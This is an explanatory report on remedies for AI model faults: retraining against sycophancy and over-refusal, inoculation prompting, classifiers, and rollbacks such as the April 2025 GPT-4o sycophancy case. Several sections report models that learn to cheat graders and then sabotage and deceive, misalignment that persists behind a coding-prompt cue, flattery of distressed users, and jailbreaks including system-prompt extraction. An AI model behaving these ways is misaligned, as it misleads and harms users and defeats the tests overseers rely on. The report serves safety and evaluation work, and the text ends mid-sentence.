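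The researchers used chat-like prompts to train the model with the usual remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *Conditional misalignment*, misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic ones. A team that tested the model only on chat-like prompts, the format used in the repair training, would have wrongly concluded that the model was fixed.

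The researchers got better results by changing the prompt in the training where the model learned to cheat. They added a line that made cheating acceptable. One version said that the task was unusual because the model only had to make the grading script pass. The model still cheated, but its cheating led to much less sabotage and deception. This technique, called inoculation prompting, reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. It doesn't stop the cheating itself, so the developer still has to fix the tests that reward cheating.

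*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) explains why requesting an unwanted behaviour in the training prompts may reduce how much of it a model learns. If the request already makes the model misbehave, training need not change the model's general tendencies much to produce the misbehaviour, so most of it is absent in ordinary use, when the request is absent. One experiment on sycophancy used maths solutions in which the correct answer always matched the user's guess, so a model could learn either to do the maths or to agree with the user. Adding the request to such prompts reduced how much of the unwanted behaviour the model learned, without much loss of the useful skill.

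Inoculation requires the team to know in advance which behaviour it wants to avoid. Wichers and colleagues also found that it sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and that longer training sometimes weakened its benefit.

Dubiński and colleagues also found that the bad behaviour can persist but appear mainly when a cue is present. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of harmless conversations and code with hidden security holes. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. With a system prompt instructing it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 25%.

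Further training on good conversations did better. After 10,000 of them, a model previously trained only on the bad code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt and about 0.1% without it. That is a successful repair for most purposes, though the remaining fault is still concentrated in responses to the coding prompt, which a standard test wouldn't include.

Inoculation can create new cues for the unwanted behaviour. In one experiment, a model trained with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying sometimes adopted the unwanted persona when told *never* to adopt one. The effect is smaller when a model trains on answers that it wrote itself, or on answers that include reasoning. Anthropic's study used both, which may be why inoculation worked so well there. These experiments used small amounts of supervised training on deliberately bad data, so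 the rates are a poor guide to commercial models. But the results suggest that a re-audit could check any format or setting that resembles the data behind the original fault.

### Competing rewards for over-refusal

Reinforcement learning is a natural way to reduce over-refusal, but a single reward for safe answers teaches a model to refuse whenever a prompt sounds alarming. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) observe that reasoning doesn't help much if the model has already settled on an answer. They gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts. The models rarely explored a harmful line of thought, and when they did, their answers tended to become harmful too.

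Kim and Kumar wanted a model that could think through what a dangerous reading of the prompt would involve and still answer safely. On harmful prompts they used two rewards that pull in opposite directions:

reasoning reward = min(M(z), 0.3)

answer reward = 1 − M(y)

Here z is the reasoning, y is the final answer, and M is the highest harm score a moderation system gives to the text. The cap of 0.3 means the model gains nothing by making its reasoning more harmful than that. On harmless prompts, the reward measures only how helpful the answer is.

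Their first attempt added the two rewards together and applied the total to the whole response. The answers soon became as safe as they could get, so the model could raise its reward only by making its reasoning more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made the answers to them less helpful. The researchers then left out responses whose answers were already fully safe, but this made the reasoning less exploratory, because safe reasoning and safe answers usually occur together. The version that worked applied the reasoning reward only to the reasoning tokens and the answer reward only to the answer tokens.

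They combined resistance to attacks, S, and willingness to answer harmless but alarming prompts, C, into one score:

Q = √[(S² + C²) / 2]

The new model, SEAR-1.5B, scored 0.930. A version trained the same way but rewarded only for its answer scored 0.892, and one trained with a single combined reward scored 0.910. SEAR-1.5B also beat TARS-7B, a safety-trained model more than four times its size, which scored 0.909.

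A combined score can hide a shift from one objective to the other, and this formula slightly favours models with uneven scores. A model with S = 100% and C = 80% gets 0.906, while one with 90% on both gets 0.900. A team should therefore compare S and C separately before concluding that discrimination has improved. Another test gives some support to the claim that the model learned to recover from harmful reasoning. When the researchers replaced the start of its reasoning with harmful text from another model, its answers scored 0.901 for safety on one set of prompts, compared with 0.869 for the model rewarded only for its answers.

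SEAR-1.5B is much smaller than typical commercial models, so the method may work differently in larger ones. It also produces harmful reasoning by design, such as the steps of a blackmail scheme, which a developer would have to hide from users.

### Resisting wrong users and accepting right ones

For sycophancy, the equivalent danger is that the model learns to contradict everybody. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*. They collected 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly, added a hesitant user who suggested the right answer, and counted how often the model accepted the correction.

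Their own method, SMART, trains the model to reason its way to an answer. A search procedure first explores many lines of reasoning, branching more often where the model is unsure. Each step then earns a reward:

progress = uncertainty about the correct answer before the step − uncertainty after it

A reasoning step that only repeats the user's opinion earns little reward unless it brings the model closer to the truth. Reinforcement learning then favours reasoning that makes progress and ends in a correct answer.

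The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first column of figures shows accuracy when the user's question contained a mistake, and the second shows the share of valid corrections the model accepted. GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning, and here it rewarded only the final answer.

| Method | Accuracy when the user is wrong | Valid corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step | 7.5% | 73.3% |
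| Fine-tuning on examples of disagreement | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 50.3% | 79.6% |

When prompted to think step by step, the model still agreed with nearly everyone, right or wrong. Fine-tuning on disagreement made it somewhat better at resisting mistakes but led it to reject many valid corrections. Across the three models in the study, the models accepted 27% to 47% of valid corrections after this fine-tuning, compared with 65% to 80% with SMART. SMART was also the best at resisting mistakes, and a change in the threshold for agreeing can't alone explain doing best on both measures.

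The users in the correction test gave no evidence, so the acceptance rate means little on its own. The combination of the two columns makes SMART's result persuasive.

Some of the improvement depended on wording. In another test, where the user challenged a correct answer, SMART raised LLaMA2-7B's accuracy from 12.4% to 51.6% when the challenge was "I don't think that's right, are you sure", a phrase used in training. With a differently worded challenge that the training hadn't used, accuracy was 38.9%. The model had learned something general, but a test that reused the training phrase would have overstated how much. The method also needs questions with known answers, so it wouldn't directly fix flattery about a business plan.

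### Correcting the reward itself

Another approach is to work out how much the reward favours agreement and subtract only that much. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive this correction mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. People who compare answers for RLHF may prefer ones that agree with the user. A reward model trained on their choices then learns to favour agreement, and reinforcement learning amplifies that preference.

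Let π_base(y | x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x before this stage of training. In an idealised form of RLHF, training produces the policy

π\*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp[β r(x, y)] / Z(x)

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible answer. The reward is r, and β sets how strongly training optimizes for it. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training makes answers with a high reward more likely, regardless of why they received it.

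Now let A(x, y) be 1 if the answer agrees with the user's stated or implied belief and 0 if it doesn't. For prompts where that belief is false, the researchers look for the policy π that solves

minimise KL(π ‖ π\*) subject to E_π[A] ≤ E_base[A]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. E_π[A] is the share of the new policy's answers that agree with the false belief, and E_base[A] is the same share for the original policy. The aim is to keep the new policy as close as possible to the fully trained model without making it more sycophantic than the model was before this training.

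The solution is to run the same training with a penalty on agreement:

r_corrected(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ(x) A(x, y)

λ(x) = max{0, (1/β) log[m₁(x) / m₀(x)]}

Here m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the original model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its other answers. Before dividing by Z, training multiplies the total probability of the agreeing answers by m₁ and that of the others by m₀, so agreement grows if m₁ is larger. The penalty then multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by exp(−βλ), which equals m₀/m₁. Both groups are now scaled by m₀, so their shares return to their original values. Within each group, answers with higher r keep their advantage. If m₁ is no larger than m₀, λ is 0 and the penalty has no effect.

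Suppose that a model originally agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, with β = 1, m₁ = 4 and m₀ = 2. (The figures are invented.) Ordinary training raises agreement to

(0.3 × 4) / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 2) = 46%

The penalty is λ = log 2, or about 0.69. It halves the weight of the agreeing answers, and agreement goes back to 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.4) = 30%.

Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not suit new prompts. The researchers therefore also propose a single λ for all prompts with a false belief, which limits sycophancy on average but not on every prompt.

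The penalty doesn't apply when the user is right, so in theory it avoids the over-correction that Beigi and colleagues measured. But to apply it, the developer needs to know which prompts contain a false belief and have a reliable detector of agreement. Agreement can be subtle, as when an answer mentions only the facts that suit the user, and a model under training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The constraint also leaves in place any sycophancy the model had before RLHF.

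Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested the diagnosis but not the correction. They used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts that contained a user's mistake. The agreeing answers got the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. The paper cites earlier work in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score from the reward, so there is reason to expect the penalty to work. Nobody has yet shown that this minimal penalty preserves more of the model's other abilities than a cruder one.

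### Does the training method matter?

Even a well-chosen set of examples can have different side effects under different training methods. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on the same data, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The data were ordinary questions about mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, so the study measures how training for another purpose affects safety.

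Plain supervised fine-tuning was the baseline. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. ORPO adds a similar comparison to the supervised loss. Another method penalises the model for moving far from its original probabilities, measured by KL divergence. The last two were inoculation prompting and conditional fine-tuning; conditional fine-tuning puts a label such as "safe" before each prompt.

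After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, jailbreaks succeeded about equally often under all the methods. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens the success rates differed, and they had risen most steeply for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. At 800,000 tokens of mathematics, ORPO had the lowest attack success rate, 8.7%, but its accuracy on the maths questions was only 60.0%. Inoculation prompting had an attack success rate of 9.3% and an accuracy of 73.5%. For most purposes, inoculation prompting would be a better choice than ORPO, because its accuracy was 13.5 points higher and its attack success rate only 0.6 points higher.

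The averages over all amounts of training are less clear. On the mathematics data, ORPO again did best, at 6.8%. But inoculation prompting averaged 10.1% and the KL penalty 11.5%, both worse than the 8.5% for plain supervised fine-tuning. On the other three subjects, every method averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of nearly 2 points. These figures don't justify choosing one method over another for safety in general.

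The methods also differed on a personality test for narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. After long training on mathematics, models trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or inoculation prompting gave more answers that matched these traits. ORPO and the KL penalty produced no significant change. Inoculation prompting did well on jailbreaks at the largest training size but no better than plain fine-tuning on the personality test, so a team that ran only one of these tests would misjudge the method.

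Anthropic's advice set has 3 million tokens, nearly four times as many as the longest training run in this comparison. The study also used mid-sized models and trained only small sets of added weights, so its results may not carry over to a repair of that size. A team can find out by training two or three versions of its own model on the same repair data, each with a different method, and testing them for jailbreaks, lost abilities and the original fault.

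## When should a developer roll back to an earlier version?

Retraining can take weeks, which is too long to leave some faults in place. If an update introduced the fault, the developer can return the product to the previous version. This restores all of the earlier version's behaviour, so the team doesn't need to know which part of the update caused the fault. But a rollback also discards the update's unrelated improvements and brings back any faults the update had corrected.

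### What a rollback needs

A developer can roll back only if it kept the earlier version, and outside companies that build on the model depend on the developer to keep that version available. OpenAI sells access to dated snapshots, which are fixed copies of a model, and for a time it also sold "chatgpt-4o-latest", the version of GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February 2026 and hasn't provided a dated snapshot of the later GPT-4o. The newest GPT-4o snapshot dates from November 2024, so a company whose product relied on the model's behaviour in 2025 can't go back to that version.

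The old model must also work with the software around it. An update may come with a new system prompt, new tools or a new way of storing users' details, and the old model may handle these badly. Claude Code's length limits, for example, were written for one model but also applied to two older ones. If a user continues a saved conversation after the rollback, the restored model's input includes the withdrawn model's answers, so some of the fault may persist in that conversation.

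Finally, the team needs to know the old version's faults. Before switching, it can run the audit's failing prompts on the old version to estimate how much the rollback will help.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025, and OpenAI updated it several times under the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates of the update that failed.

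OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Over the weekend, users posted examples of extravagant praise. When one user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", ChatGPT called this "incredibly powerful" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*). OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

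By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt late that night and began a full rollback on Monday 28 April. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. On Tuesday afternoon, Altman said it was complete for free users and that paying users would follow.

The change to GPT-4o's system prompt was a stopgap. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, published the differences between the old and new prompts, using copies that a well-known jailbreaker had extracted. The old prompt contained instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The new one contained instructions to be warm and honest and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

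OpenAI later confirmed that the line about the user's vibe wasn't responsible, although it had looked like the cause and an employee had at first blamed the system prompt. Other observers said the line had been in the prompt long before the update. A line that was already there can't by itself explain why the behaviour changed, although it may have made the new model's tendency worse. OpenAI published no measurement of its prompt changes, and even a measured improvement wouldn't have shown which edit helped, because it removed the old line and added the new instruction at the same time.

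### How the update passed its tests

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to sycophancy in combination.

One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

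An invented example shows how two acceptable changes can add up to a bad one. Suppose that the primary reward scores a frank answer 1.0 point above a flattering one, and that two changes each shift the comparison by 0.6 points towards flattery. In the idealised form of RLHF described earlier, training multiplies the odds of the frank answer over the flattering one by exp(β × lead), where the lead is the difference in reward. With β = 5, the results are:

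| Training | Lead of the frank answer | Its odds are multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward only | 1.0 | 148 |
| With either change | 0.4 | 7.4 |
| With both changes | −0.2 | 0.37 |

With either change alone, training still favours the frank answer, but by a much smaller margin. A test that checked only which answer wins would miss this drop, so the test needs to measure the margin too.

OpenAI evaluated the combined model before release, so testing the parts separately can't be the only cause of the failure. Its tests included mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current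 and former OpenAI employees.

OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which gave a small share of users the new version and compared their behaviour with everyone else's. Users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. But the measures included thumbs-up ratings, which were also now part of the training reward. A model trained to earn approval should do well on a test that counts approval, whether or not its answers have improved. Short comparisons may also favour flattery that becomes tiresome with constant use, as the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested at the time.

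People who tested the model by hand were less impressed. OpenAI says some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning. Three employees told them that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

OpenAI released HH despite a feeling that something was off, because the A/B results were good, and later called this the wrong decision. Such a feeling is hard to weigh against thousands of user ratings, but it can suggest a new test. The company could have delayed the release to count how often HH and its predecessor agreed with users who were wrong. It has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good.

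### A sycophantic version came back

OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, described this version as more balanced. But Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, made the personality too sycophantic. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in February 2026 also says that the March version remained sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had improved the model's performance in mathematics, science and coding.

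Both descriptions can be true, since GG could be much less flattering than HH and still flatter users too much. Neither of OpenAI's statements includes a sycophancy score for either version, so establishing how much the rollback helped requires independent tests.

Going back to GG was still reasonable because it removed the worst behaviour within days, but treating the complaint as closed would be a mistake. GPT-5, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as less validating and more likely to push back against delusional thinking, didn't become the default until August, more than three months after the rollback.

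Their investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't show how often the model caused a crisis, since people already in distress also use chatbots, but they extend well beyond the four days of the April update. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025 and died in April. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that his parents are suing OpenAI, which denies responsibility and attributes the harm to his misuse of the product.

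### Withdrawal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI made this partial rollback to preserve what users had valued in the old model.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts from the nine days around the change. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. One person who used GPT-4o in a creative business called its removal without notice "a huge blow". Lai argues that the loss of choice helped turn individual complaints into collective protest. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are better evidence of why users objected than of how many did.

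OpenAI similarly explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to a new model and that some preferred GPT-4o's warmth. But that warmth also features in complaints against the company. The family of Austin Gordon, who died by suicide, alleges in a lawsuit that GPT-4o encouraged his death. The family says he had stopped using ChatGPT for several days after GPT-5 arrived and was relieved when GPT-4o returned (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths*).

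On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models now offered the personality controls and creative help that users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. People briefed on the decision gave the Journal another reason, saying that officials had said in internal meetings that GPT-4o's potential for harm was difficult to contain.

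The 0.1% usage figure is a poor measure of how many people wanted GPT-4o, because only subscribers paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it in a submenu for every new chat. Even so, the figure could represent hundreds of thousands of people. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, at least one of which demanded Altman's retirement instead of the model's.

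By then a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. In October 2026 eight states also sued OpenAI over harm to children and misleading claims about safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The states' complaints concern ChatGPT as a whole, and Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that no court has established the allegations.

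Users often said that GPT-4o's replacements lacked empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, compared GPT-4o with two later models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, on 14 scripted conversations about emotional problems. They ran each conversation five times per model, and a language model scored the answers out of 10.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
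| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models detected crises better, but they were also more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. In the conversation about panic attacks, the score for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.68 with GPT-4o to 7.64 with GPT-5-mini. Replacing the model therefore seems to have reduced one kind of error and increased another.

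This doesn't prove that the protesters imagined the change. All three models had a median empathy score of 9, which left little room for a difference to appear. Keeman and Keeman also used GPT-4o through the API, which may have been a different version from the one ChatGPT's users had known. GPT-5-mini is also smaller than the models OpenAI offered as replacements.

### Reverting one component

If the developer knows which component caused the fault, it can revert that component and keep the rest of the update. Anthropic did this with Claude Code when it restored the old effort setting and deleted the length limits without withdrawing Opus 4.7. A developer can revert prompts, settings, classifiers and routing rules this way if it has kept the old versions.

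A reward signal can't be removed on its own after training, because its effects are spread through the weights along with everything else the model learned. To keep HH's other improvements, OpenAI would have had to repeat the training without the ratings signal and test the result. A full rollback was faster, and it was also safer while the diagnosis was uncertain.

A developer can also keep an old model in service but limit its use. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could move sensitive or emotional conversations to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Users could still choose GPT-4o for work such as fiction, but it handled fewer of the conversations where mistakes were most dangerous. Wu reports that some users objected to the switching.

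### When to repair the new version instead

A rollback is worthwhile only if the old version is better overall during the time it takes to prepare a repair. As a rough rule, a team should roll back if

(h_new − h_old − b) × T > s

where h_new and h_old are the daily harm from the faults of each version, b is the daily value of the update's other improvements, T is the number of days until a repaired version is ready, and s is the one-off cost of switching, including the risk of an outage. These quantities have no natural common unit, so the formula is mainly useful for finding out which of them would change the decision.

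Suppose that h_new is 10, h_old is 2, b is 3 and s is 10. The rollback gains 5 points a day, so it is worthwhile if the repair will take more than two days. If the old version has most of the same fault, so that h_old is 7, the daily gain is zero and the rollback is never worthwhile. Returning Codex from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.4 would have been pointless because GPT-5.4 had a goblin habit too. Going back from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.2 Instant would have undone the regression on sexual content but brought back the needless refusals that the update was meant to fix.

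Security fixes raise b. If they raise it from 3 to 9 in the first example, rolling back loses one point a day, however long the repair takes. The loss can be larger if the flaw is public, because attackers know what to try. For example, reverting Claude Fable 5's July classifier would have spared programmers some mistaken blocks but reopened the bypass. In such a case, the team should keep the fix and improve the classifier, or add the fix to the old version before restoring it. The second option works only if the fix is separate from the weights, as a classifier is.

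## How should a team choose among the remedies?

The four remedies differ most in how quickly they take effect and how much else they change. The table describes typical cases, and a particular product may differ.

| | Prompt change | Classifier | Targeted fine-tuning | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to deploy | Hours to days | Days to weeks | Weeks to months | About a day, if the old version is ready |
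| Reach | Every conversation that uses the prompt | Flagged traffic wherever the classifier runs | Every product that uses the new weights | Every product that returns to the old version |
| Reversibility | Easy | Easy | Possible if the old weights still exist | Easy, but the fault returns |
| Precision | Low for "do less of this", better for a fact or procedure | High for distinctive subjects, low for matters of judgement | Potentially high, with unpredictable side effects | None: the whole update goes |
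| Resistance to deliberate evasion | Low | Usually the highest | Moderate | The same as the old version's |
| Effort of verification | Moderate: broad tests on each model | Moderate: misses and false positives | High: tests far beyond the training data | Low: the old version has a record |

A system prompt resists evasion poorly because it is only one part of the text the model reads, and a determined user can add text that counteracts it. Adding a classifier means an attacker has to get past two models. Resistance to evasion matters only for faults that somebody wants to exploit, so it is irrelevant to a repair for long-winded answers.

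Researchers have rarely tried two remedies on the same failures. *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested two on agents for office work such as email, calendars and customer service. A typical failure was creating a calendar event without first checking for conflicts. One remedy added safety instructions to the system prompt. The other used guardrails, in which a second model checked each tool call for bad arguments, skipped steps and redundancy before the call ran. If a call failed the check, the agent got an explanation and up to two more tries.

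Across six models, the instructions changed the overall score by between −0.3 and +5.5 points, and the guardrails raised it by 2.8 to 7.7. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained most from both remedies. It often chose the wrong tool, so instructions about tools may have supplied information it lacked. Claude Opus 4.5 gained only 0.4 points from the instructions. In one test with that model, adding the guardrails turned 30 of 151 failed scenarios into successes and 2 of 429 successful ones into failures.

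The comparison favours an outside check, but it wasn't quite even. The guardrails used a second model and had extra attempts. That second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also generated the scenarios and judged the results, so the guardrails and the judge may have applied the same standard for a correct answer.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) compared three remedies for over-refusal that don't change the model's weights, including rephrasing the prompt and steering the model's attention. All three made models answer more safe prompts but also more unsafe ones, and attention steering increased unsafe answers the most. Safety declined less in newer models such as Llama-3.1-8B, so a team should compare remedies on its own model.

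A trained prefix is a remedy between a prompt change and fine-tuning. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers typically release major versions only once or twice a year, so known faults can persist for months. Its patch puts 50 trained vectors in front of the user's text, much like a system prompt made of numbers. Training adjusts only these vectors, so that the model imitates a safer one. On small open models, the patch substantially reduced toxic output and gender bias, while plain instructions such as "Generate safe responses" did little. A developer can remove the patch as easily as a prompt, but needs a safer model for the patched one to imitate.

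### Three further options

A team can also give users a setting, clarify the specification or accept the trade-off openly.

A user setting suits failures of length or tone, where users want different things. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. But most people still get the default, as they did with Claude Code's effort level. Anthropic eventually set that default to extra high for Opus 4.7 and high for its other models. A setting is a poor remedy for sycophancy, because the people most harmed by flattery may be the ones who choose it.

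A clearer specification helps when people disagree about whether the behaviour is a fault. In July 2026 Anthropic published lists of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block. They should block ransomware and, for now, attempts to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a vulnerability, but they shouldn't block debugging. Some low-risk tasks fall in between because they can serve attackers or defenders, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find. Anthropic would like to allow many of these tasks but blocks a large fraction as a safety margin. An auditor can use the lists to tell mistakes, such as a blocked debugging request, from intended blocks, such as a blocked exploit.

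Writing down a rule doesn't change a model. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released a sycophantic update in April 2025, and OpenAI later concluded that stated goals need to be backed by strong tests.

Accepting the trade-off is reasonable when every repair would do more harm than the fault. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes an automated system that retrains small models in production. On CLINC150, which tests whether a model recognises what a user wants, the system added 17 training examples to fix two remaining failures. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, so the system restored the earlier version instead of adding more data. On a spam filter, its repairs alternated between catching more spam and letting more legitimate messages through, and each overcorrected.

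If a team decides to leave a fault in place, it should tell users, who can then work around it or object. After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI promised to explain known limitations even for its smaller updates.

### From the finding to the repair

A team can work in five steps: judge the severity, locate the cause, contain the harm with a temporary measure, repair the cause and remove the temporary measure. If the failure is severe, the team should contain the harm before it knows the cause. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a similar process for dangerous behaviour in released models. That process starts with preparation, which for a trade-off failure would include keeping old versions available and deciding who may order a rollback.

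To locate the cause, the team reruns the failing prompts and changes one component at a time. If the failure disappears when the classifier is off, the classifier is probably the cause. If it disappears without the system prompt, the team can remove lines to find the one causing it. If the previous model handles the prompts well, the update probably caused the failure, and a rollback may help. A failure that persists after all three changes probably comes from training before the update.

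These tests have to use the public version of the product. When Claude Code kept discarding its earlier reasoning, an unrelated change to how it displayed that reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic's engineers missed the bug even when they tested external builds, and they took over a week to find and confirm the cause. The company now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version.

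A team can contain the harm with a prompt change, a classifier or a rollback, or it can restrict the product. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists restrictions on particular users, how often people can use a model, its features and its uses, up to a complete shutdown. Developers can combine these measures, but need to decide in advance what will trigger them. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, so a team facing a similar fault could switch memory off while it works on a repair.

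The repair should then change the component at fault, such as the line in the prompt, the classifier's training data or the reward signal. After the repair, the team should delete the stopgap if tests show it no longer prevents failures. A weapons classifier is an exception because it remains a useful second defence even after the main model improves.

### Judging severity

After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic proposed four criteria for rating a jailbreak, because companies and governments had no agreed way to decide which ones were urgent:

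- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth is the number of distinct harmful tasks for which it works.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The more detailed draft that Anthropic published in July adds up the four scores to place the jailbreak on a scale from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated 0 without further scoring. Otherwise, reviewers may raise the calculated level, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

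The rating also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had let a model discover Log4Shell before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would now be rated 0, because every scanner detects the vulnerability. By this standard, the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension would probably also be rated 0, since it gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models.

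The industry has since moved towards a common standard. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, a group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a very similar framework. It uses four scores from 0 to 3, two for severity and two for likelihood, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

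A shared scale leaves open who does the scoring. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies dispute the severity of outsiders' findings and set the timetable for fixes on their own. A developer that scores its own trade-off failures has the same incentive to rate them low.

Breadth matters in almost the same way for ordinary trade-off failures. The refusals over "unsafe" code in Rust affected one programming language, while sycophancy can affect advice on any subject.

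The team should assess how badly the failure could hurt the person affected, rather than capability gain, which measures help to an attacker. A model that supports a user's decision to stop taking a medicine gives nobody a new ability, so the failure would score 0 under Anthropic's draft. Comparing the model with existing alternatives is still useful, since a refusal does little harm if the user can easily find the answer elsewhere.

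The team should ask how often normal use produces the failure. Frequency is a rough counterpart to ease of weaponisation, because ordinary users trigger over-refusal or flattery without trying, whereas an attacker has to work to exploit a jailbreak.

A trade-off failure is often more dangerous when users are unlikely to notice it, unlike a jailbreak, which is more dangerous when it is easy to find. A student who gets a refusal knows it and can look elsewhere, but someone who gets praise for a bad business plan may not realize the praise is undeserved and may invest their savings in it.

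### A worked example

Suppose that a product has 10 million conversations a day and that an audit finds a failure in 0.2% of them, or 20,000 a day. The team compares the remedies over 60 days. (All the figures are invented.) Let t be the number of days before a remedy takes effect, e the share of failures it removes and s the share of all conversations it harms. If one failure counts as much as w conversations harmed by the remedy, the total harm is

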